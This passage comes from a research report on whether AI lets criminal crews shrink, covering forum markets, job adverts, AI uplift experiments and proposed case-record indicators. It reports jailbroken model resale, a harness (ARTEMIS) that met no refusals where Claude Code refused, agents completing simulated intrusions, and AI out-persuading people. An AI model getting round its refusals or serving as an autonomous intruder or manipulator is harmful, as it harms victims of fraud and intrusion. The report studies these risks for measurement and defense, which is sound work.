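Much of the study's conclusion depends on what the researchers did not find. They found no market for AI services that set up servers, manage hijacked computers or cash out the proceeds, and no serious malware for sale that incorporated a language model. They argue that if such tools worked, somebody would be selling them or writing guides to them, as happened with earlier innovations. A seller would profit, and anyone who demonstrated a reliable method would gain status.

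The strength of this argument depends on how likely offenders would be to stay silent if AI did work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is very useful for these tasks. If useful AI would go unmentioned 20 percent of the time and useless AI 90 percent of the time, silence should lower that chance to 18 percent (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9)). But if successful offenders tend to keep quiet, so that useful AI would go unmentioned 60 percent of the time, silence should lower it only to 40 percent.

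Offenders discussed the uses of AI that worked, such as spam and fake accounts, and this is the researchers' best evidence that they would discuss other successful uses too. But discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods had matured. Little discussion of a use could therefore mean either that it hasn't worked or that it has become routine. However, the researchers found no early peak for AI agents like the one for articles.

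A criminal market for AI tools may also fail to appear because offenders can use tools that are already available. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents. The lone intruders described by Anthropic, AWS and others also relied on commercial models or free platforms. Investigators found several of these intruders through company records or exposed servers, so a study of forum adverts could easily have missed them.

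Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) argues that offenders used to solve AI problems together on forums but now run models privately, which leaves defenders with less to observe. Flashpoint, which sells monitoring of criminal forums, does not estimate how many offenders have made this change. It also says that criminals develop and trade AI tools in vetted forums and encrypted chats, where a company with access should still be able to see them.

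In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analyzed 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Seventy-three came from XSS and Exploit, which admit people only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers rated 32 percent of the threads as highly expert. Offenders were still mostly experimenting with AI, and they saw more promise in using it for scams than for malware. But the researchers warn that participants may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some may be undercover analysts.

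The researchers did find an early market for automation. A seller on Exploit offered an AI caller that would phone victims in several languages and could transfer them to the buyer's call centre. Others offered to build custom AI systems. One such developer claimed five years' experience with AI, and another user replied that they "might recruit you for my team", which would have added an AI developer to the crew.

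Findings also depend on which forums are studied and when. Hughes and colleagues saw users share very little advice on writing prompts, apart from jailbreaks. But Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes experienced users sharing prompt templates and whole workflows in 2026, and a security researcher told Axios that people on hacker forums regularly discuss strategies for writing prompts.

Leaked private messages are better evidence than forum posts because the people who wrote them did not expect an audience. *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that Black Basta used ChatGPT for the same mundane tasks as any software developer. That supports Hughes and colleagues, but the leaked messages end in September 2024, before agents could carry out most of an intrusion. Messages from a group active in 2026 would be much more informative.

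RUSI also explains that established ransomware groups might show little interest in AI that finds more victims because they already have plenty. When the group Cl0p used a single software flaw to take data from more than a thousand victims, it showed signs of struggling to manage them all. AI that sorts stolen files or helps with negotiations would save labor where such a group is short of it.

### AI crime tools for sale

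The figures security companies use to report a booming market for criminal AI mostly measure how much people talk about it. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that the company Halcyon counted 38 posts mentioning AI-powered tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. CSO Online (2026) calls these "AI utility posts". Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy* (2026), apparently about the same count, describes them as forum posts about AI hacking tools. All three sources describe a count of posts, so a seller who posts one advert fifty times would add fifty to the total.

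The Russian security company BI.ZONE analyzed more than 7,400 posts for BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026). Flashpoint's total is about 3,000 times as large.

| Source of the count | Period | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | Criminal AI products named in 50 threads | 27 |
| Halcyon, in Muncaster | February 2026 | Posts mentioning AI-powered tools | 1,486 |
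| BI.ZONE | Published June 2026 | AI-related posts on underground sites | Over 7,400 |
| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | Posts discussing or advertising AI for crime | Over 22 million |

Counting the AI products marketed to criminals would overstate how much choice they have. Of the 27 products that Dupont and colleagues found, 21 came up only once or twice. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports that many products resell access to a mainstream model with a jailbreak added. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* also reports that supposedly independent criminal models depend on commercial ones. According to CSO Online, some sellers using the well-known name WormGPT take the money and deliver nothing.

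Most of the offers Halcyon found were for jailbroken or stolen access to AI services, with ChatGPT accounts starting at 10 cents. This supports the view that offenders mainly want the same models as everyone else. ReliaQuest, a security company, reaches a similar conclusion from a forum discussion in which members blamed the lack of a capable "AI hacker" on the limits of current models and the cost of building a new one. But offenders can automate much of an attack with an existing model, as JadePuffer's operator did. RUSI stresses that a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw that operation, which fits BI.ZONE's view in June 2026 that full automation was not yet possible.

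Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) gives a stronger assessment of the market for criminal AI tools, which it says matured in 2025. Sellers of almost every notable tool promised help with phishing. Phishing required little technical skill even before AI, so these tools may attract customers without adding much to what they could already do.

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) lists criminal AI subscriptions from $8 to $100 a month. Most Conti employees earned at least ten times the highest of those prices. The $100 product, APEX AI, would be a bargain if it could replace a coder, but its seller warns customers that it works "for you, not instead of you" and that serious projects require skill in using AI. The low price does not prove that the product is poor, since competition can push the price of a useful tool down to what it costs to run.

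Halcyon also found an AI call centre product that could replace many people. It supports 25 languages and adds background noise to make the calls more convincing, and its developers supposedly trained it on more than 150,000 calls. None of these market reports compares a buyer's staff before and after the purchase, so they don't show whether the product shrinks crews.

### Job adverts and the price of access

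Job adverts are more direct evidence about crew size because they show who offenders still want to hire. Kaspersky's *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025) reports that the number of résumés and vacancies on underground forums doubled between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, then stayed level into 2025. Arabian Business' *Dark web attracts laid-off workers and teenagers as job posts surge* gives the sample as 2,225 posts.

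According to SecurityBrief UK, ReliaQuest found that job posts on forums including Exploit and RAMP more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and by the middle of 2025 had already matched the total for 2024. Neither company found that hiring had fallen as AI improved, but both sets of data end by July 2025, before offenders widely adopted AI coding.

The number of adverts also depends on turnover as much as on crew size. A crew with ten jobs that replaces everyone twice a year places 20 adverts a year, while a crew of 20 whose members stay for two years places about ten. The number of adverts could therefore rise while crews shrink.

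In 2025, 55 percent of the job posts in Kaspersky's sample were résumés rather than vacancies. In an earlier Kaspersky study, summarized by Reed (2023), the share was 26 percent (229 of 867). This looks like a change from a shortage of workers to a surplus, which fits the complaints about scarce freelance work. But the earlier study selected adverts by keyword, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

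Kaspersky attributes the surplus to global layoffs and an influx of younger candidates. Hughes and colleagues suspect that AI's main effect on cybercrime may be to put legitimate programmers out of work, leading some of them to turn to crime. More applicants would make hiring cheaper, giving crews less reason to replace people with software.

Developers accounted for 61 percent of the adverts in the earlier study, and intruders for 16 percent. Developers' work is also the easiest to automate with AI, and Sophos found forum members worried about losing jobs in malware development and scripting. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists, some from recruiters known for hiring coders and other staff. The adverts don't show whether a specialist is replacing two or more coders, which would shrink the crew, or joining them, which would enlarge it.

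*Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) cites Chainalysis figures showing that the price of access to a victim fell 69 percent, from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. AI may have made break-ins cheaper by reducing the labor they require. But ransom payments also fell in 2025, as large organizations refused to pay and attackers turned to small businesses. Access to a small business is worth less to an extortionist, so the price could have fallen without AI. Whatever the cause, $439 is less than half the monthly pay of even a low-paid Conti employee, so a small crew has less reason to employ someone just to get into networks.

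## Experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers and fraudsters

Prices and job adverts change for many reasons, so researchers can't use them to isolate what AI contributes. They can do so in an experiment, where they decide who gets AI and give everyone the same task. But experiments differ from real crime because the participants are volunteers, the targets have agreed to the attack, and the work doesn't include laundering money.

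### What each kind of experiment can measure

Whether a result is about skill, hours or headcount depends on what the researchers compare.

| Design | Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| People randomly given AI or not | Similar people on the same task | Skill, if they are beginners; hours, if researchers time them |
| AI alone against professionals | AI's results and those of people who do the job for a living | Whether AI could fill a role, and at what price |
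| AI alone on timed tasks | Tasks AI completes and the time skilled people need for them | How many hours of skilled work AI can do in one task |
| Teams of different sizes, with and without AI | What each extra person adds | Headcount |

To measure skill substitution, researchers need beginners with AI, beginners without it, and experts. If their average scores are *N*<sub>AI</sub>, *N* and *E*, AI closes this share of the skill gap:

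*(N*<sub>AI</sub> *− N) / (E − N)*

With invented scores of 65, 20 and 80, the share is 45/60, or 75 percent. Testing the AI alone is also worthwhile. If it scored 70 without help, the beginner would have made the result worse.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared all four groups, though on computer-based biology tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of such studies. It lists what appears to be the same trial, in which 57 beginners were about four times as accurate with AI. It also lists a randomized trial of 153 beginners in a real laboratory, where AI produced no significant gain on the main outcome and only a modest benefit on intermediate steps. The two trials used different tasks, but together they are a reason to be cautious about assuming that a beginner who does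 well on a computer test could also do the job.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studied learning among beginners who used AI for "capture the flag" exercises, in which people break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. A beginner can finish such an exercise with AI while learning very little. Real cases such as the FortiGate campaign are still better evidence of what beginners can do in an intrusion.

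With a fixed task, researchers can also measure the hours saved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to a newer or an older Anthropic model and gave them up to eight hours of active work to make a program run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older model achieved in eight, a saving of 45 percent. Because everyone had AI, this is the gain from a better model, not the gain from using AI at all. The same design would work for a simulated intrusion.

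### AI agents against professional intruders

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these professionals and several AI agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work over four days. The researchers scored every weakness by how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

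The researchers also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to others. They ran it with two sets of models.

| Participant | Valid findings | Score | Rank among all 15 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 | 1 | About $60 (average US salary) |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 95.2 | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 | $18 |
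| Weakest professional | 3 | 25.4 | 13 | About $60 (average US salary) |

The second-place finish and the price of $18 an hour in the study's abstract belong to different versions of the agent. The version that finished second, ahead of nine professionals, cost about as much per hour as a professional. The $18 version beat five of them, one by only 0.2 points. Models have become much cheaper since then, so the price now matters less than the fact that an agent could do the work.

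ARTEMIS reported more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces. It missed a serious weakness that 80 percent of the professionals found, because exploiting it required using a graphical interface. But it got into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load its page.

Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed. It found each of them with at least one level of hint, which suggests that it had more trouble recognizing where to look than carrying out the attack. An experienced intruder could give such hints to many agents at once. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents let one expert do more, as they apparently did for GTG-2002, than that they let anybody do an expert's job.

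Every professional worked alone, so the study did not test teams, but its results suggest what extra people would add. Together, the ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses, almost four times as many as the best individual, because most weaknesses appeared in only one or two people's reports. More testers would therefore help a defender who wants to fix everything, but an attacker may need only one way in, and each of the ten found at least one critical weakness that gave high-level access. One skilled person was therefore often enough for that part of an intrusion before AI.

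### Attacks that take a skilled person hours or days

Finding a weakness is only one part of an intrusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a long attack without help. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated networks in which the model starts with access and must reach a final target. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete.

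AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model became the first to finish the whole range in spring 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which imitates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten.

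These results cover one role, the intruder, and work that would take a person 20 hours, or half a working week. They don't show how many people an attack needs, because one person could also have done that work alone. But a crew attacking ten companies at once would need 200 hours of an intruder's time, and an agent could let it avoid hiring more intruders.

Researchers often summarize such results as a "time horizon". They time skilled people on many tasks, let a model try the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate. In the usual version, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

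*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)*<sup>β</sup>*)*

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t = h*, the model succeeds half the time. Crews may care more about higher reliability, which makes the horizon much shorter. If β were 1, for example, the 80 percent horizon would be only a quarter of *h*.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results. In November 2026 public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software, so the results apply most directly to the work of a group's coders.

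Studies of attack skills alone show similar growth but used older models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study involving ten security professionals. The study estimated that two models from early 2026 had a 50 percent horizon of about three hours, and that this horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80 percent horizon on its own cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. Two newer models then far exceeded that trend and completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure how good they are.

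The human completion times behind these figures are less certain than the curves make them look. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that doubling times change by less than 10 percent under every alternative method. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so 27 hours could really be anything from 12 to 62.

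Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. A crew's own coder, who already knows the software, might need much less time. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. Decisions about which victim to attack or what ransom to accept rarely have either. The 27 hours should therefore not be read as the time a crew saves, or as the length of a job that AI can take over.

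Models do worse when the work requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A criminal group may have lower standards and be satisfied with a decent guess about what a victim can pay.

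Much of the labor in large crews doesn't require a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Conti's testers did this kind of work, repeating the same checks every few hours, as do the chatters in scam compounds, who send many short messages. Whether AI replaces them depends on its cost and reliability, and models could do many of these tasks long before they reached a horizon of 27 hours.

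### Phishing emails and persuasion

Fraud experiments mostly measure whether a message works, not how long it took to write. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues tested targeted phishing, in which each email uses personal information about the recipient. When an AI system researched and wrote the emails alone, 54 percent of recipients clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. The share was 56 percent when a person checked the AI emails, and 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails.

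The study had 101 participants in four groups, so each percentage comes from about 25 people. With groups that small, the AI could actually have been more than 25 percentage points better or worse than the experts. The gap between targeted and ordinary emails is too large for chance to explain. AI's main contribution was probably to reduce the work of targeting, since nobody had to look up each person and write to them individually.

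In a follow-up with Reuters in 2025, 108 older volunteers in California received phishing emails written by popular chatbots, and about 11 percent clicked. The test included no human-written emails, so it shows that the chatbots' emails could work but not whether they worked better or worse than a person's. Neither test went as far as stealing money.

Fraudsters spend far more time on conversation than on writing a single email. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for one side, and then rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had talked to a chatbot about something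 unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 best performers from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the unrelated chat. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. It persuaded more people to donate and got larger donations from those who did.

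The donations were real, which makes the result more relevant to fraud than a change of opinion would be. But giving a pound of unexpected money to a well-known charity is very different from sending your savings to a stranger. Canvassers also usually speak to people, but here they had to type every message. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, which scam workers use all day to send scripts and chatbot replies.

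The most useful result for studying fraud comes from a test in which Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Under those limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it answered in under a second, with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers attribute the AI's usual advantage to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation.

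The slower AI is the better model of a romance scam, because a fraudster posing as a lonely widower can't send 300 words in a second, and participants rated the slower AI as more human. It was only as good as a well-prepared expert, but that is enough to matter for crew size, because the same software can hold thousands of conversations at once and an elite debater can hold only one.

In the donation experiment, human canvassers held 1,020 conversations with a median length of ten minutes, or roughly 170 hours of work. The AI held about 1,500, which would have taken people about 250 hours. The researchers did not measure how many staff it would take to run the AI outside an experiment, where somebody has to find targets and deal with technical problems.

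Real targets are also harder to reach than the participants Hackenburg and colleagues paid, because most people who receive a scammer's first message don't reply. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and after about four and a half months the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters little for a fraud that takes the money on the same day. Romance fraud takes weeks, but the fraudsters keep up contact every day, as the AI did in the week-long romance-baiting trial.

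### From hours saved to people replaced

None of these studies varied the number of people who worked together, so estimating crew size from their results requires a further calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion takes 100 hours of an intruder's time, 40 of a coder's and 20 of a negotiator's. If AI does 70 percent of each job, that leaves 30, 12 and 6 hours, a total of 48, which one person could work in little more than a week.

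Time was not necessarily the reason for having three people, however. If the crew had four weeks, one person could have worked the original 160 hours without AI. It needed three people because none of them could do the others' jobs. Let *R* be the hours that remain, *T* the hours each person has before the deadline, and *S* the smallest number of people who have all the necessary skills between them. The crew then needs at least

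*max(R/T, S)*

people, with *R/T* rounded up.

| Situation | Hours left | People needed for the hours | People needed for the skills | Smallest crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, four weeks | 160 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AI does 70% but supplies no missing skills | 48 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The intruder can now do the coder's remaining work | 48 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The intruder can do both other jobs | 48 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
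| The same, but with only 16 hours per person | 48 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, AI saves 112 hours, but the crew stays the same size. In the last row, one person has every skill needed but not enough time, perhaps because the victim would notice the attack within two days.

The remaining 30 percent may also be the hardest part of each job. If AI writes all the routine code and leaves only the faults it can't fix, the 12 hours of coding require a better coder than the original 40 did. Somebody also has to check what AI produces. If every four hours of work that AI takes over require one hour of checking, the total rises from 48 hours to 76.

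Published results can supply only some of these numbers. A randomized trial of beginners would help estimate *S*, and one that timed experts would help estimate *R*. Time horizons and tests against professionals show which tasks AI might take over, but not how long a person still spends instructing the AI and checking its work.

Researchers could test this more directly by randomly assigning people to work alone or in groups of three, with or without AI, on the same simulated operation. Suppose that without AI 20 percent of individuals and 60 percent of groups succeed, and that with AI the figures are 70 and 80 percent. Two extra people would then raise the success rate by 40 percentage points without AI but only 10 with it, which would be evidence that AI favors smaller crews. If AI instead increased the gain from extra people, Becker and Murphy's prediction that better knowledge favors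 larger teams would hold here too. The tasks would have to require different skills, or the trial would measure only the value of extra hours.

### What the experiments leave out

Offenders can't always use the model that researchers tested. In Lin and colleagues' study, Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS met no refusals even when it used the same underlying model. Safeguards therefore depended on both the model and how someone used it. Offenders can also download open models, which have no company to enforce the rules. AISI found that the most capable open model it tested, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. A result from a closed model is therefore closer to a forecast of what offenders using open models could do in the following year.

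Defenders were also missing or passive. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In Lin and colleagues' test, the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. In one exercise in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an agent facing no active defender took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered in a simulated company network in just over four hours. When the researchers added AI defenders, at least one set-up kept the attacker from reaching any of its targets.

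Mistakes do more harm to an attacker when a defender can respond. An agent that finishes a range in three of ten attempts will almost certainly succeed if it can keep trying. But if half of all failed attempts alert a defender who shuts the attacker out for good, the agent's chance of ever succeeding falls to 46 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.65). A crew may still benefit from a skilled person who can prevent mistakes that would alert a defender, or recognize a false alarm.

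No intrusion experiment required anyone to collect a ransom, and no fraud experiment required anyone to move stolen money. Participants in the persuasion study could give to a famous charity through a trustworthy platform, so the AI did not have to earn the trust that an extortionist needs from a victim. If the supply of money mules already limits a bank fraud crew, even AI help that produced a perfect result in one of these tests would not raise the crew's proceeds.

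### Why offenders may do better than the tests suggest

Other features of the experiments make AI look weaker than it is. Lin and colleagues used models from 2025, and better ones have replaced all of them. On its shorter tasks, AISI limits how much computing a model can use to make comparisons over time possible, and says this understates what models can do. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no point at which extra computing stopped helping. A criminal who expects a large ransom can spend more on computing than a research budget allows.

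The software around a model also affects how well it performs. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS but 19.4 in another agent system, on the same network and with the same instructions. People in experiments have a few hours or days to find out what works, while an offender can spend months on it and reuse the results against every new victim, as GTG-2002 did with a file of standing instructions.

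Agents can also find attack routes that people overlook. In a test on its own systems, AISI found that a model could link five separate steps to reach other users' data. The model usage cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

Offenders can also choose their victims. A test against a well-defended network shows whether AI can break into that network, but most criminals have no reason to attack it if they can find an easier one. AISI's weakly defended ranges may be fairly realistic for someone like the FortiGate offender, who gave up on well-defended networks.

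## Indicators that could show whether crews are shrinking

Only records of real cases can show what crews have done with AI, since experiments are limited to what it could do for an offender. Very few useful records exist. The criminologist Maras (2026) points out in *AI crime* that there is no global standard for collecting data on AI crime and no agreed categories or criteria for measuring it. Most public information comes from press releases and news reports about individual cases.

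Much of the missing information is simple. Investigators would need to record the same few facts about every case, including cases that don't involve AI, and analysts would need to allow for crews that nobody catches.

### A standard record for each case

Each record should describe one operation, because an operation has a beginning, an end and a set of victims even when the crew has no fixed membership. The table shows a possible record for the three Japanese students who obtained phone lines in other people's names.

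| Field | What to record | The students' case |
|---|---|---|
| People charged | Number, with the date of the count | 3 (arrested) |
| People identified | Everyone the evidence points to, named or not | 3, plus whoever sold them passwords |
| Roles filled by the crew | Each role and how many people shared it | Programming, ordering lines, selling them |
| Roles filled by hired services | What the crew bought or rented | Obtaining the customers' passwords |
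| Roles filled by software | AI and ordinary software separately | A program ordered the lines; ChatGPT helped to make it |
| Months of activity | First to last known act | About 6 |
| Victims | People or organizations | Customers behind about 2,500 phone lines |
| Proceeds | Money received, before costs | About $50,000 |
| Prior skill | Training, jobs, contests, earlier offenses | The oldest led the programming |
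| Who established AI use | The source and its evidence | Police |

People charged and people identified need separate fields because police may arrest only a few members of a group. At the Albanian call centres, they arrested ten of up to 450. Each count also needs a date because it can change during an investigation. In the Kaikatsu Club case, police knew of two people at first and suspected at least four several months later.

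Investigators should write "none found" if they looked for AI and found no sign of it, and leave the field empty only if nobody looked. Otherwise, analysts could not identify the cases without AI, which they need for comparison. The strength of the evidence also depends on its source. A chat history on a seized laptop is strong evidence that a suspect used AI, the style of the code is weaker evidence, and a victim's impression that an email sounded artificial is weaker still.

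Recording months of activity lets analysts compare operations of different lengths, which totals alone do not allow. The students took $50,000 over 18 person-months (3 × 6), or about $2,800 per person-month. Victims of the Albanian call centres lost €50 million, or about €3,300 per person-month if the centres were fully staffed for 34 months. On that assumption, three teenagers with a chatbot were about as productive per month as the employees of a large conventional fraud business, although the teenagers probably worked fewer hours.

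Police could fill in much of the record from files they already have, but *From narratives to insight*, by the British security research centre CREST, describes inconsistent files with missing fields across the UK's 43 police forces. It suggests using machine learning to improve them, since officers' written accounts often contain details that the forms lack. A language model could draft the record from these accounts, but people would have to check it, because the model Hughes and colleagues used to label forum threads got almost all the specific labels wrong.

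### How undetected crews distort the count

Large crews are probably easier to catch than small ones, because every member can make a mistake or talk to the police. Suppose that each member independently has a chance *p* of exposing the whole crew. The chance that police catch a crew of *n* people is then

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

If *p* is 5 percent, police catch 5 percent of solo offenders and about 40 percent of crews of ten. If the two are equally common, solo offenders make up half of all crews but only about 11 percent of those caught (5 ÷ 45). The average crew has 5.5 members, but the average in police files is nine.

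This bias would matter less if it stayed constant, because a rise in solo offending would still appear in the files. But other changes can produce a similar rise in the files.

| Situation | Solo offenders among all crews | Solo offenders among crews caught |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 5% risk per person | 50% | 11% |
| More people work alone | 67% | 20% |
| Police improve, 20% risk per person | 50% | 18% |
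| AI companies give each solo offender a further 10% risk of exposure | 50% | 27% |
| Members of crews of ten run a tenth of a solo offender's risk | 50% | 51% |

A police analyst who saw the solo share rise from 11 to 20 percent could not tell from that figure alone whether more people were working alone or detection had improved. Improved monitoring by AI companies would make this especially hard to determine because it would arrive at the same time as better models.

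The table's last row drops the assumption that everyone runs the same risk. Crews can employ someone good at security, or keep their members apart. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a literature review, describes one theory of joint offending in which working together is easier, more profitable and less risky than working alone. *Differentiating Categories of Violent Adolescent Offending and the Associated Risks* found that young people who offended alone had more arrests than those who only offended with others. But the study interprets the extra arrests as a sign that the lone offenders offended more, and it concerns knives and assaults, so it is weak evidence about the risk of running a fraud.

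Analysts could correct the bias if they knew how likely police were to catch crews of each size. If police caught 5 percent of solo offenders and about 40 percent of ten-person crews, analysts would count each solo case 20 times and each crew of ten about 2.5 times. They could estimate these rates from the overlap between independent sources. For example, if an AI company knew of 200 one-person operations and police had caught ten of them, the police detection rate would be about 5 percent. That estimate would be too high if the company had tipped off the police, and it would cover only people who used that company's model.

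Even without these complications, analysts would need about 260 cases from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 11 to 20 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The most detailed Dutch study had 18 cases.

### The candidate indicators

No single source can settle the question, so it makes sense to follow several whose biases differ.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | Main bias | Change that would count as evidence |
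|---|---|---|---|
| People per operation | Police, prosecutors, Europol | Misses solo offenders and unidentified members | A lower median for the same crime, with hired labor included |
| Proceeds per head | Prosecutors, banks, cryptocurrency analysts | Secret payments; a few very profitable cases | A rise for the same crime and the same kind of victim |
| Share of roles done by software | Investigators with seized devices or leaked chats | Investigators overlook AI, or assume it from the style of the code | Roles that people used to fill no longer have anyone in them, hired or not |
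| Wages and adverts for exposed roles | Forum researchers, security companies | Staff turnover; false or repeated adverts | Pay for chatters, translators or coders falls relative to pay for couriers |
| Prior skill of first-time offenders | Police, courts | Suspects' own accounts; police publicize striking cases | More untrained people complete technical tasks without human help |
| Accounts and human actions per campaign | AI companies | Shared accounts; offenders who use other models | Fewer human instructions per victim |
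| Trials that vary team size | AISI, universities, evaluators such as METR | Volunteers; no stolen money to move | Extra people add less with each new model |

Of the indicators in the table, only people per operation and the trials concern crew size directly. Proceeds per head would also rise if a crew kept all its staff and used AI to defraud more people. For people per operation, the median is safer than the mean because a few very large networks dominate the mean in Europol's figures. The table omits the number of groups because ransomware groups broke up for reasons unrelated to AI.

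Pay is more informative than the number of adverts. EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU program that works with Latin America and the Caribbean, reports in its *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI* that AI makes recruiting cheaper and lets criminal networks reach more people faster. A crew could therefore post ten times as many adverts for the same number of jobs. But adverts can also misstate pay, since none of the scam compound survivors whom the UN interviewed received the full salary they were promised. Advertised pay is probably more reliable for freelance coders, who can refuse to work for someone with a bad reputation.

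Prior skill is hard to measure because beginners learn. Hughes and colleagues argue that new forum members value the company of other offenders as much as the knowledge they gain from them, and that people who describe AI as a hacking instructor underestimate this. Someone without training who writes malware six months after joining a forum may have learned from a chatbot, from other members or from both. The case record should therefore include who helped a first-time offender, and police should look for school records, job histories and old code as well as asking the suspect about earlier experience.

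AI company logs are the only source in the table that can show how much a person did during an attack. Suppose an operator sends 200 instructions in the spring and breaks into ten organizations, then sends another 200 in the autumn and breaks into 40. Instructions per victim have fallen from 20 to five. That would be good evidence of labor saving if the victims were equally hard to attack. The company would have to leave out messages in which the operator only argued with the model about a refusal, or stricter safeguards would look like more human work. The number of accounts is much less useful because it doesn't reveal the number of people.

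AISI already has some of the material for the trials. It ran more than 20,000 tests of 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. In each scenario, it tested how models responded to a non-technical individual, a technically skilled individual and an organized group. Law enforcement experts helped write the scoring rules, which covered whether an answer could be used in a fraud and whether it improved on an ordinary web search.

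These tests graded the models' answers and did not measure what groups of different sizes achieved with them. A follow-up could give the same scenarios, with simulated victims, to volunteers working alone or in threes. Repeating it with each generation of models would show whether the larger teams' advantage was shrinking. Some volunteers in each round should get the same old model, so that researchers can tell whether better results come from the newer model or from more capable volunteers.

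### Separating AI from raids and rented services

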